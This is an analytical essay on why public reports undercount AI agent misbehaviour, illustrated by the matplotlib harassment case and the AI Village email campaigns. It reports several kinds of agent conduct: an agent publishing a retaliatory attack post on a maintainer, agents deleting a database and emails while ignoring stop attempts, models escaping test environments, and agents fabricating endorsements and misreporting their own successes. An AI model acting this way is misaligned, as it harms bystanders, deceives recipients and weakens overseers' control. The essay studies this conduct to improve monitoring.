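# Selection effects in bystander-discovered agent misbehavior

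## How an agent's act becomes a public report

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages, running code or filling in forms, over many steps and with little supervision. Agents sometimes do things that nobody wanted, and some of the public evidence of this comes from people and organisations who had no part in running the agent but were harmed by it and reported the harm. This evidence is valuable mainly because it does not depend on the companies that build and run agents being open about problems, but its main weakness is that people report only what they notice.

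Two cases from 2026 differ in how easy the agent's act was to notice. In February, an agent submitted a small change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, closed the submission. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written against him (Willison, 2026), which he could hardly miss. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes an error by the author's own personal-assistant agent. A logging fault gave the model a web error page instead of its source material. The model turned the error into an industry analysis about a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system delivered it as a routine digest without raising an alarm. Outsiders know of this error only because Wu chose to publish it.

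Someone who learned about agents only from complaints would hear a lot about public attacks and almost nothing about silent errors, regardless of which is more common. This distortion is a selection effect, which arises because some events are more likely than others to enter the evidence. Its size, and what we can still infer about how often agents misbehave, depend on what has to happen between an agent's act and a public report of it.

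### Agents and their bystanders

Researchers do not agree on a definition of "agent". *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, instead set four conditions: a system had to work with little oversight, pursue a high-level goal without step-by-step instructions, cope with vague requests, and change its environment through tools. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines agents more broadly, as systems that accomplish tasks by interacting autonomously with the world.

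An agent's act can involve three parties. The developer is the company that trained the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The operator is the person or organisation that starts the agent and gives it its task. A developer testing its own model is also the operator. A bystander is anyone the agent affects who neither deployed it nor asked it for anything.

Chatbots have fewer bystanders than agents because a chatbot's bad advice or malicious code usually does harm only when a person reads the output and acts on it. An agent, as Staufer and colleagues point out, can do the damage directly. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. PocketOS had chosen to use the agent, but the deletion also affected rental companies and drivers who had not. According to Live Science's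 *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the rental companies lost reservations, and some could not find the records of people arriving to collect a car.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) lists several smaller intrusions that are easy to imagine: an agent alters a colleague's code, cancels another passenger's travel or edits a shared record. At least one such case has been reported publicly. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) cites a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harms, that an agent removed another gym member from a waitlist.

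An agent affects more people when it repeats an error. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares an agent that orders supplies with a clerk who does the same job. A clerk who misreads a page places one bad order, but the agent keeps placing bad orders until someone corrects the page or stops the agent. Each order affects suppliers and competitors who never took part in the delegation.

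### What a count of reports leaves open

How often agents misbehave matters most to people who must decide whether to deploy them. They may rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) is in effect a safety case. It argues that the company's summer 2025 models pose no significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

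An argument of this sort may need a base rate, which is how often a behaviour occurs per unit of exposure. Exposure is the amount of agent activity in which the behaviour could have occurred, counted in runs, tasks or messages. Both differ from propensity, which is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way when it has the opportunity. A model might retaliate nearly every time a human rejects its work and still have a low base rate of retaliation per task, because humans rarely reject its work. If operators used the same model in busy code repositories, the base rate would rise even though the model had not changed.

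Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count of reports mixes people's readiness to report, the scale of use, and the frequency of harm per unit of exposure. In their worked example, rough estimates from partial data suggest that US conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. Conversations in which users sought support about self-harm rose faster, from 4 million to 12 million. The number of harmful conversations therefore grew by two thirds while the rate fell from 60% to about a third, and nobody could have detected that fall without an estimate of exposure.

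### The steps from act to report

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a public incident database as a series of filters. Five steps matter for an act that harms a bystander.

The act must first affect someone outside the deployment. An insulting email affects its recipient on arrival. A wrong figure in a database affects nobody until somebody relies on it, and a failed intrusion attempt may leave no victim. Near misses are therefore excluded at this first step, although they are as much evidence of an agent's propensity to misbehave as successes are.

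Someone then has to notice the act. The target of an insult notices it readily, but a data error can pass for correct data. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how such errors build up. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 professional fields, asked for an edit and then for its reversal, and compared the result with the original. After 20 edits, the three strongest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, had corrupted about 25% of the content on average. Later models may do better. More important here than the amount of damage is its form. The errors were few and severe, scattered through text that otherwise looked sound, so a casual reader would have little reason to check.

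Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents that had lasted between 13 hours and 60 days while every automated indicator showed normal operation. A person reading the system's output caught roughly 70% of these silent failures, while thousands of automated tests caught almost none. The record covers a single system with an attentive owner, and includes only failures that eventually surfaced. A bystander, who has no reason to inspect the output of a stranger's agent, would presumably do worse.

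A person who notices harm may still be unable to attribute it, which means establishing that an agent was responsible, whose agent it was, and which model it used. A traveller whose booking vanishes will probably blame the airline. Quiet harm is harm that the victim either doesn't notice or doesn't connect to an agent. Agent products do little to make that connection easier. For 21 of the 30 agents in their index, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI, and only seven publish stable identifiers that websites could use to recognise them.

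Even a victim who suspects an agent has only half the evidence needed to trace it to an account. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's server. That company sees the traffic but cannot tell whose account is behind it. The firm that hosts the model has logs tied to accounts but does not know which of its many sessions caused the problem. Investigators can use platform records and legal process to match the traffic to an account in a single case, but Chocron and colleagues doubt that they could keep up with many cases.

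Partial attribution limits what readers can conclude from a report. If nobody learns which model was running, the case is evidence about agents in general but not about any one model's base rate. The operator's instructions matter too. A commenter on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), a blog post on the matplotlib affair, objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. Ezell and colleagues similarly complain that contributions to incident databases are voluntary and usually lack the sensitive records, such as the model's written reasoning, that would help explain an act.

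Someone must then report the harm, which takes time, a place to publish and a motive. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agent systems. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of what the agent did, and one clearly showed a way for an affected person to challenge an action. The sample was not representative, and undisclosed complaint routes may exist, but bystanders cannot use routes they don't know about. Organisations may also have reasons to keep quiet, for instance when a report would reveal their own weak security.

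Last, others must repeat the report widely enough for an outsider to find it. Journalists do much of the repeating, and *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) observes of the AI Incident Database that they prefer surprising and controversial stories. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. The chance of coverage also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance, expects public attention to AI to increase reports and growing familiarity to make each incident less newsworthy. An agent's attack on a volunteer was news in February 2026, but a similar attack may not be once many have happened.

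### The detection probability

The steps combine into a short formula for any one kind of act:

expected reports = number of acts × chance noticed × chance attributed × chance reported

The number of acts includes only those that affected a bystander, and a report counts only if it spreads far enough for outsiders to find it. Each chance applies only to acts that passed the previous step, so "chance attributed" means the share of noticed acts that someone traces to an agent. The product of the three chances is the detection probability, the chance that an act of a given kind ends up in the record.

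The numbers in the following example are invented.

| Kind of act | Acts | Noticed | Attributed | Reported | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public insult | 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 360 |
| Silent data error | 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5 |

The insults make up 9% of the acts and almost 99% of the reports. An insult is 18 times as likely as a data error to be noticed, then 8 times as likely to be attributed and 5 times as likely to be reported. None of these assumptions is extreme, but together they make an insult 720 times as likely to become a public report. Mengesha and colleagues make the same point about real databases, where biases at successive stages "compound multiplicatively".

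Suppose further that all these acts came from one million agent runs. The true base rates would be one insult per thousand runs and one data error per hundred. A safety case that divided the reports by the runs would underestimate the insult rate by a factor of about three, which is tolerable for some purposes, and the data error rate by a factor of 2,000. It would also wrongly rank insults as more common than data errors, which might lead the developer to focus on insults instead.

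In principle, dividing the number of reports by the detection probability gives an estimate of the number of acts, but that probability is least known where it is smallest. If the data errors had a detection probability of 0.001 instead of 0.0005, the same five reports would point to 5,000 acts instead of 10,000, and the reports alone would not show which figure was right. Estimating the missing cases requires outside information of the kind that drug-safety researchers use for unreported side effects. With 1,000 data errors instead of 10,000 and a detection probability of 0.0005, the expected number of reports would be 0.5, so the most likely outcome would be no reports. How much can be concluded from an absence of reports is a separate statistical question.

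### Three routes of discovery

A harmed bystander who notices an agent's act is one of several sources of public knowledge about it. An outside researcher may search public servers, code repositories or web archives for traces of agents. A developer or operator may conduct a log review, which is a search of its own records of what its agents did. Discovery by a bystander or an outside researcher counts as outside discovery because neither is the agent's developer or operator.

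The probability of detecting the same act differs by route. A researcher can find an act that no victim noticed, but only if it left a public trace that has survived and looks enough like an agent's work to turn up in a search. A researcher would therefore miss a private email, however offensive it was.

A developer that reviews its logs can find acts that the victims overlooked. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reported that Philadelphia police learned of the July submission only when Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in their records, marked as spam. The developer also knows which model was running, so attribution is much less of a problem. It can also count the runs it searched, while a bystander's complaint never includes the number of runs in which nothing happened.

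Log review, however, depends on the developer being willing to check its logs and publish what it finds. The logs are also incomplete. Chocron and colleagues note that a company hosting a model sees the calls to the model but not what the agent does elsewhere, and an agent running on its operator's own machines may leave the developer no log at all. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that companies which invest more in detection find more violations. A long list of disclosures may therefore be due to a thorough search as much as to a badly behaved model.

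The routes are also connected, so the chance of detecting one act can depend on whether somebody has already detected another. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), that disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine 141,006 of its own evaluation runs, in which it found three incidents of Claude reaching the open internet. Anthropic began the review on July 23, and the earliest incidents dated from April. Had the Hugging Face intrusion stayed hidden, those incidents might have gone unnoticed for longer.

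## The agent that published an attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh's dispute with an agent over a change to matplotlib left an unusually full public record, which includes the code submission, the comments beneath it, four blog posts by Shambaugh and a statement from the operator. Most people harmed by an agent could not assemble such a record, which limits what we can learn from the case about agents in general.

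### The sequence of events

On February 10, 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun opened a pull request on GitHub, where matplotlib's volunteers keep their code. A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can accept or refuse. The agent behind the account went by MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own computer. The request, as copied in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, proposed replacing one function call with a faster equivalent, for a speed gain of 24% or 36% depending on the case.

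Shambaugh closed the pull request. The project was receiving many poor submissions written with AI, and its policy required a human who could show that they understood any new code. The maintainers had also reserved this task for beginners. Shambaugh had found the improvement himself, and had spent longer measuring it and writing it up than the change itself would have taken. His closing comment pointed out that the account's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent.

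The agent's reply linked to a blog post dated February 11, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had gone through his past contributions and searched the internet for personal information to write the post. The post accused him of prejudice and insecurity, and presented some invented details as fact. *WTF*, Mossdorf's report for the German technology site heise, quotes a passage in which the agent compared its own 36% speed-up with a 25% speed-up by Shambaugh. The 36% figure came from measurements Shambaugh had published with the task.

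Other maintainers objected, and Shambaugh wrote a patient reply meant mainly for future agents reading the page. Within about a day the agent published an apology, admitting that it had broken the project's code of conduct. It then kept submitting code to other projects. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up varied too much between machines to be worth having, so they would have refused it from a human too.

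Shambaugh spent hours on the day of the attack drafting his own account, then asked readers to help analyse the agent's activity. One of them, Robert Lehmann, sent a spreadsheet that showed how to do it. With a fuller set of data, Shambaugh found that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack 8 hours into that period.

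The operator eventually came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had left the agent running for six days after the attack and did not explain why. Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down, and the account became inactive.

### How far the operator steered the agent

In an account that Shambaugh published, the operator described supervising the agent with replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. After the agent reported the negative reaction at matplotlib, the operator told it to act more professionally. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Taken literally, one sentence of the denial means that the operator did tell the agent what to say. The most likely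 explanation is a missing "not", but outsiders can't verify this.

The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down, to champion free speech and not to be an asshole. It contained no instruction to retaliate and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. OpenClaw agents can edit this file themselves, and the operator claimed not to know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

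Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human wrote it while posing as an agent. Several details favour the first explanation. The agent produced long, well-researched posts faster than a person could have, and their style differed from the operator's misspelt prose. It also apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for someone trying to provoke people. But the operator is anonymous, could have invented the personality file, and was able to message the agent throughout the 59 hours. On the possibility of a human impostor, Shambaugh cites a Tsinghua University estimate that people posing as bots accounted for 54% of activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

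The activity analysis is weaker evidence on this point than it first appears. No one works for 59 hours without a break, so a person could hardly have typed everything. But an operator could have ordered the attack with one short message, and GitHub's records don't include the operator's instructions to the agent. In *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* (Weiss, 2026), an interview with an actuarial magazine, Shambaugh accepted that someone could have been steering the agent for part of the time. The attack had taken only an hour or two to produce. Willison likewise thought that an OpenClaw agent might do this unprompted, but that an operator could also have arranged it very easily.

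Shambaugh argues that whether the agent acted on its own or on instructions matters little to the people who may be attacked next, because easy, untraceable harassment is a threat either way. That is reasonable as a warning, but the distinction matters a great deal for estimating propensity. An agent that retaliates on its own when someone rejects its work has a different fault from one that follows an order to defame somebody, and a developer would test for the two differently.

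The confession also did not establish which model wrote the attack. The operator had switched between several models from several companies, so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. Nobody has publicly identified the model, so the case cannot count towards any one model's base rate.

### What made the case visible

Everything important happened where anyone could read it. The pull request, the rejection and the replies showed dates and account names, so Lehmann and Shambaugh could reconstruct three days of activity without anyone's permission. The evidence was also hard to delete. The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026) reported that someone had taken down the attack post, but that the commit that added it to the agent's website was still accessible. Shambaugh later asked GitHub to keep the account online as a public record.

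The agent also published its complaint as a long blog post with the victim's name in the headline. It did so partly because the operator had told it to keep a blog and post frequently, which the operator found more convenient than receiving messages. A model with the same propensity but no blog might have left a curt comment and moved on to the next project, and hardly anyone would have heard about it.

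The victim, Shambaugh, called himself "a uniquely well-prepared first target". He had experimented with coding agents and was following OpenClaw's spread, so he knew that a 1,100-word rant did not mean that an obsessive person wished him harm. He had also removed his details from data brokers' lists and frozen his credit reports. He told Weiss that he "totally got lucky" because the agent identified itself as an agent, its prose did not read like a human's, and he had the technical background to understand what was happening. Even so, he told Weiss that he was not certain at first whether it was an agent or a person.

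An attack on someone without these advantages, say a school administrator who turned down an agent's request, could go unrecorded for several reasons. She might never see the post. Shambaugh worried that an employer would ask a chatbot to review his job application and that the chatbot would find the attack and repeat its charges. An applicant in that position would learn only that she had not been hired. If the administrator did see the post, she would probably blame a person. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer project curl and has dealt with poor AI-written bug reports for two years, told The Register that he might not immediately spot an AI arguing back on its own. Even if she correctly guessed that an agent was responsible, she would still need time to write about it and somewhere to publish.

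Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone like Shambaugh has a 95% chance of noticing such an attack, a 90% chance of attributing it to an agent and a 90% chance of reporting it. The detection probability is then about 77%. If the same chances for someone like the administrator are 50%, 10% and 20%, the detection probability is 1%, or an average of one report per hundred attacks.

Staying silent would also have left the agent's version unanswered. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog rather than to his account or the full discussion.

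A less visible harm from the same software was reported at about the same time. *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, describes agents that set up dating profiles, sometimes without their users' knowledge. In at least one case, the fake profile used a real person's photographs without permission. Unlike the matplotlib maintainer, that person had no dispute with an agent and was not sent a link to a blog post. People in that position may never find out if neither they nor their friends use the dating service.

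### Whether open source is overrepresented

If visibility matters this much, open-source software should account for a larger share of reported misbehaviour than of actual harmful acts, because people there work in public and in writing. Nobody can directly observe its share of harmful acts, which a proper test would require, but researchers have measured how much agents do in open source.

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) has the largest count among the studies discussed here. It collects pull requests written by five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. An earlier version of the dataset appeared in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025).

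| Dataset | Pull requests | Projects | GitHub users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version of July 2025 | 456,535 | 61,453 | 47,303 |
| Later version, up to August 1, 2025 | 932,791 | 116,211 | 72,189 |
| Popular projects within the later version | 33,596 | 2,807 | 1,796 |

A project counts as popular here if more than 100 GitHub users have starred it. For these projects, researchers can also read about 39,000 discussion comments and 29,000 review verdicts. Most of the work was ordinary. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) sorted 33,549 of the requests by type and found that 43% added features, 24% fixed bugs and 12% changed documentation. Codex wrote about 65% of the requests in the popular projects.

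AIDev is a good measure of exposure, but it doesn't give a rate of misconduct. Li and colleagues list failure patterns and security problems among the topics that others could study with the data. Dividing the one famous attack by AIDev's 932,791 pull requests, to get a rate of about one in a million, would be meaningless because the attack took place six months after the data end and involved a kind of agent that the dataset does not cover. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), AIDev identifies agents by their official bot accounts, by labels that their platforms attach and by technical data stored with the code. All three methods could miss an OpenClaw agent that has its own account.

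The total also overstates how often agents approach strangers. A Copilot request begins when a project's maintainers assign the agent a task, so those maintainers are not bystanders. Copilot accounts for 4,970 of the requests in popular projects. The relevant denominator for estimating how often agents attack people who reject their work would be the number of unsolicited requests that humans refused, which is certainly much smaller than the total.

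Still, anyone can download these data and search them for misconduct. Outsiders have nothing similar for most office work. An agent's email sits in the sender's and the recipient's mailboxes. A job applicant whom an agent wrongly screens out gets the same rejection as other unsuccessful applicants, and could discover the error only by comparing many applications. A wrong charge on a bill looks like a clerical mistake. If an agent files a medical referral under the wrong patient, the evidence is in confidential records, and the patient who needed the referral notices only a long wait. Outsiders can't see private programming work either. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), which draws on AIDev, cautions that its findings do not extend to private code.

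Harm in private systems does sometimes become public. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that in February 2026 an OpenClaw agent deleted hundreds of Summer Yue's emails and ignored her attempts to stop it remotely. Yue was using the agent herself, so she knew at once what had deleted her messages. The incident was newsworthy because she was Meta's director of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Someone who gets no reply because a stranger's agent deleted their message would not know the cause, and their case would be less newsworthy.

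A serious objection to treating open source as overrepresented is that it may produce more reports because agents really do behave worse there. Anyone can submit code to a public project, and maintainers often reject submissions, so an agent has many chances to clash with strangers. Hobbyists can also run agents there with hardly any supervision, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. A hospital would presumably be more careful about what it connected to its records.

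Reports alone are not enough to tell which of these explanations is right. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a million agent runs in public projects lead to 20 reports and a million runs in email lead to one. If the detection probability is 10% in public projects and 0.5% in email, each million runs included 200 harmful acts and the base rates are equal. The same reports could also come from equal detection probabilities and a base rate 20 times as high in public projects, or from smaller differences in both.

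The limited evidence suggests that the objection is only partly right. Shambaugh told Weiss that most of the poor submissions to matplotlib still came from people driving AI tools, and Stenberg had the same impression of the reports sent to curl. Fully autonomous agents therefore seem to have been a minority in early 2026, even in the field best known for them, though they may still have been more common there than in a billing department. The direction of the visibility bias is hard to doubt, because outsiders can't easily detect a misfiled referral, however often it happens. The size of the bias remains unknown without counts of agent activity in the private fields.

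### News coverage as a filter

Public evidence still has to attract attention, and newsworthiness is only loosely related to the amount of harm. The clearest measurements come from research on disasters. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) examines about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002 and estimates that a food shortage had to kill roughly 40,000 people to have the same chance of coverage on American television news as a volcanic eruption that killed one. Disasters that coincided with other big stories, such as the Olympic Games, received less coverage and were less likely to receive American relief.

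The two mechanisms plausibly carry over to AI agents, although these ratios do not, because the harms are smaller and of a different kind. A silent data error, like a food shortage, has no single moment that a reporter can describe, whereas the attack on Shambaugh had a named victim, a quotable text and an obvious quarrel. The attack also came only weeks after OpenClaw's release, when journalists were already writing about OpenClaw, so a story about one of its agents had a ready audience.

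Coverage soon spread well beyond matplotlib users. PC Gamer retold Shambaugh's blog post. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, took its explanation of the rejection from MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that publishes news summaries, although the original discussion was public. Gizmodo was more sceptical and thought some of the reactions too credulous. These articles rest largely on the same few documents, so they do not separately confirm what happened.

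On February 13 the technology site Ars Technica published a story on the affair with quotations that Shambaugh had never written. He noticed because he was following the coverage and knew his own words. He guessed that an AI tool had invented them because it couldn't access his website, which blocked such tools. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) reports a different explanation from the reporter, Benj Edwards. Edwards said he had a fever when he tried to extract quotations with an experimental tool, which refused because the blog post discussed harassment. He then pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, ended up with a paraphrase, and didn't check it against the original. The site retracted the story on February 15. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) called the fabrication a serious failure of its standards, and the company later fired Edwards.

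### Counting the case and generalising from it

One risk of the publicity is counting the same act several times. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* groups six reports about the attack. Four are Shambaugh's own posts, one is The Register's article and one is Ars Technica's retraction notice. Someone who counted reports would record six events instead of one, and two thirds of the records would come from a single witness.

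Counting incidents instead of reports removes most of the duplication, but not all. The database lists the fabricated quotations separately, as incident 1392, and OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026) also classifies that episode as an AI incident. The quotations did real harm and belong in a database of AI failures, but they are not agent misbehaviour, because a journalist pasted text into a chatbot and published the output. A careless tally of events connected with MJ Rathbun could still include them. News coverage can also prompt other victims to come forward, which distorts counts over time, and merging duplicates cannot correct this.

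The other mistake is to treat a vivid case as typical. Removing duplicates doesn't prevent this, because the one case that remains became famous for being extraordinary. If Shambaugh's 75% estimate is right, the case probably shows that an agent with a fairly tame personality file can publicly attack a stranger without being told to. It doesn't show how many other agents would do the same. Shambaugh predicted that "the next thousand people won't be ready," but that shouldn't be read as an estimate of how many victims there are.

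The outcome of the case may be even less typical. The agent apologised, the code was unimportant, and Shambaugh told Weiss that he did not consider the post libellous and that it had not bothered him personally. He had also published a rebuttal almost immediately. A developer that took this outcome as normal might rely on public complaints to detect misbehaviour by agents already in use. Such complaints would reveal harm to victims who resemble Shambaugh, but seldom harm to the job applicant or the patient.

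## Unsolicited emails from the AI Village agents

Nobody knows how many agents have attacked strangers without making the news, because most operators publish no record of what their agents do. Sage, a small non-profit that has run the AI Village experiment since April 2025, does publish its agents' activity, so outsiders can compare the number of emails the agents sent with the number of people who complained.

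### How the experiment works

Each agent has its own computer, full internet access, a Google account with email, and a group chat with the other agents. Every one to four weeks, Sage gives them a new open-ended goal, such as raising money for charity or playing chess, and then its staff mostly leave them alone. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) classifies the human role as "setup-only" and puts the project's cost at about $50,000 a year. Tekofsky counts 19 models and 16 goals between April and December 2025 in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* The Village was still running in mid-2026, according to AI Digest, the website where Sage publishes the project.

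Sage operates the AI Village. Anthropic, OpenAI and the other developers supplied the models but had no part in running the experiment. Anyone can read the agents' chat, memory and written reasoning on the website. The site also has a short history of each goal, which is much easier to read than the logs but less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the histories of the three goals described below, and Sage warns that they may contain errors.

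### False endorsements in autumn 2025

On October 20, 2025, Sage told the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. The agents built a web tool that checks whether a person qualifies for benefits. Reddit blocked their attempts to advertise it, so on October 28 they turned to email. According to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), they contacted more than 50 organisations that day and had sent 60 to 70 emails by October 30. In November their goal was to make a popular daily puzzle game. AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle* reports that they sent another 120 to 150 emails to games journalists, schools, technology publications and healthcare organisations' wellness programmes.

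Tekofsky reported a higher total in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, a November 21 post on Sage's site. Four Claude models had tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks, and most of the emails contained errors or invented claims.

The charity Heifer International politely declined the benefits tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined it but had also "validated" it, and the agents began to cite Heifer as an endorsement. Claude Opus 4.1 eventually wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool globally, even though it had a rejection from Heifer recorded in its own memory. In emails about the game, Claude Haiku 4.5 falsely claimed that major healthcare organisations across the country had deployed it, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 included testimonials from teachers who did not exist.

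The logs include truthful emails as well as false ones, so we can calculate a base rate from them, which we couldn't do from complaints alone. More than half of the Claude agents' emails contained something untrue, while all seven of Gemini 2.5 Pro's were accurate. This is poor evidence that the models differ in their propensity to write falsehoods. Tekofsky noticed that most of the agents promoting the game stayed accurate for the first five to ten emails, so Gemini may have stopped before it began making errors. The 300 Claude emails were also far from independent, since one agent's mistake about Heifer spread to the others through the chat.

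The number of emails that arrived is harder to establish. Tekofsky estimates that only a few dozen reached a person, because the agents had made up most of the addresses. The agents reported higher figures for the puzzle game. They said that all 60 emails to healthcare organisations arrived and that 6 of 29 to technology and gaming contacts bounced, which would make 83 deliveries from part of one campaign. The two accounts may be compatible, because an email to a general "wellness" address can arrive without anyone reading it. The agents also reported their own successes unreliably. Still, the game's web statistics showed 25 visitors, with roughly half of the traffic attributed to the emails, which suggests that a few recipients opened the link.

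Heifer was the only charity to reply, and two of its staff members each sent a rejection. Neither Sage's accounts nor the later news coverage mentions a recipient who complained publicly. The public learned of the false claims through Sage's own review of the logs. But Tekofsky's post presented the emails mainly as amusing evidence about whether models lie, and Sage did not yet tell the agents to stop emailing strangers.

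Staff and viewers casually reading these public logs missed every case of intentional fabrication that a deliberate search later found. In the November post, Tekofsky wrote that Sage had not noticed any case of an agent stating in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then doing so. The false claims prompted Sage to review 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning, and it found 64 cases in which an agent stated an intention to fabricate something and then did it.

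### Thank-you notes in December 2025

On December 22, Sage asked ten agents to do "random acts of kindness", as many and as wonderful as possible, for a variety of people. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. The instructions did not mention email, but several agents decided to email thank-you notes.

AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) gives a running total of 118 acts by Christmas Eve and 157 by Christmas Day, although its introduction refers to "hundreds" of emails. The 157 figure is the most specific available, but it is not an exact count of emails to strangers. Agents also thanked one another and offered technical help, and it is unclear how many of those acts the total includes. The agents also did not follow the rule about confirmation. They counted each email after carefully checking that it appeared in the "Sent" folder, while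 the goal's history records one confirmed positive response, from a woman with a chair-caning business.

One of the notes went to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language and the UTF-8 text encoding. Willison (2025) traced it through the Village's logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*. Claude Opus 4.5 had found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the author's email. It then wrote six paragraphs praising his work. Pike posted the email on Bluesky with a furious, obscene reply, aimed less at Sage than at the AI industry's use of resources and its effect on society.

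At least two other recipients replied to the agents to object. Dan Abramov, a programmer known for his work on the web library React, told Opus that spamming people was not kindness and asked it to raise the matter with the other agents. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, wrote "Stop." Outsiders know about these replies only because Sage publishes its agents' activity. The site's history of the goal mentions Abramov and van Rossum but not Pike, so a reader needs both Sage's record and the news to find these three objections.

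The email to Pike was easy to attribute because it named the model and the project, linked to the Village's website and warned that the sender was an AI system. Even so, Willison saw comments from people angry with Anthropic, which had not run the experiment.

On December 26 Adam Binksmith, one of the Village's creators, told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. About half an hour later he extended the ban to code submissions and comments on GitHub. Sage also added the email rule to the agents' standing instructions. In a reply to Willison, Binksmith conceded that Sage should probably have done this during the poverty goal. He thought the emails had wasted very little of people's time, but the reaction had been more negative than Sage expected. Willison first wondered why Sage didn't disable the accounts, then realised that an agent with a web browser could sign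 up for another.

The complaints therefore led to a rule, which Sage's own reading of its logs had not done. They also renewed attention to the events of the autumn. Readers in a Hacker News thread traced Pike's email to the Village, and one then pointed to Tekofsky's month-old post about the 300 emails.

### Explaining the difference in attention

| | Autumn | December |
|---|---|---|
| Emails attempted | About 300 | About 157 acts, many of them emails |
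| Emails delivered | A few dozen according to Tekofsky; at least 83 by the agents' count | Unknown |
| Content | Promotion, mostly with false claims | Thanks and praise |
| Recipients | Charities, journalists, schools, healthcare organisations | Programmers, academics, educators, charities |
| Known private objections | None | Two |
| Known public complaints by recipients | None | One |

Anyone who relied on public complaints would have recorded one unwanted thank-you note and no false endorsements, although the agents had written well over 100 emails with false claims. But small numbers alone could explain why no one complained publicly in autumn, even if the recipients' fame, the content and the date made no difference. If all 157 December acts were emails that reached someone, about one recipient in 157 complained publicly. At that rate, the chance of no public complaint in autumn would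 be about 80% if 36 emails reached a person, and about 59% if 83 did.

Still, fame probably mattered. The three known objectors are all prominent programmers, but many recipients were not. da_grift_shift, a Hacker News commenter who looked through the logs, found emails to educators, after-school programmes and charities. The December emails had similar content and went out in the same week, so comparing their famous and obscure recipients comes closer to isolating the effect of fame than comparing December with autumn. But nobody has published how many emails each group received. The agents sought out famous people, which would produce more famous objectors even if fame had no effect on willingness to object. Most of the famous recipients, including Linux creator Linus Torvalds and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, are not known to have complained.

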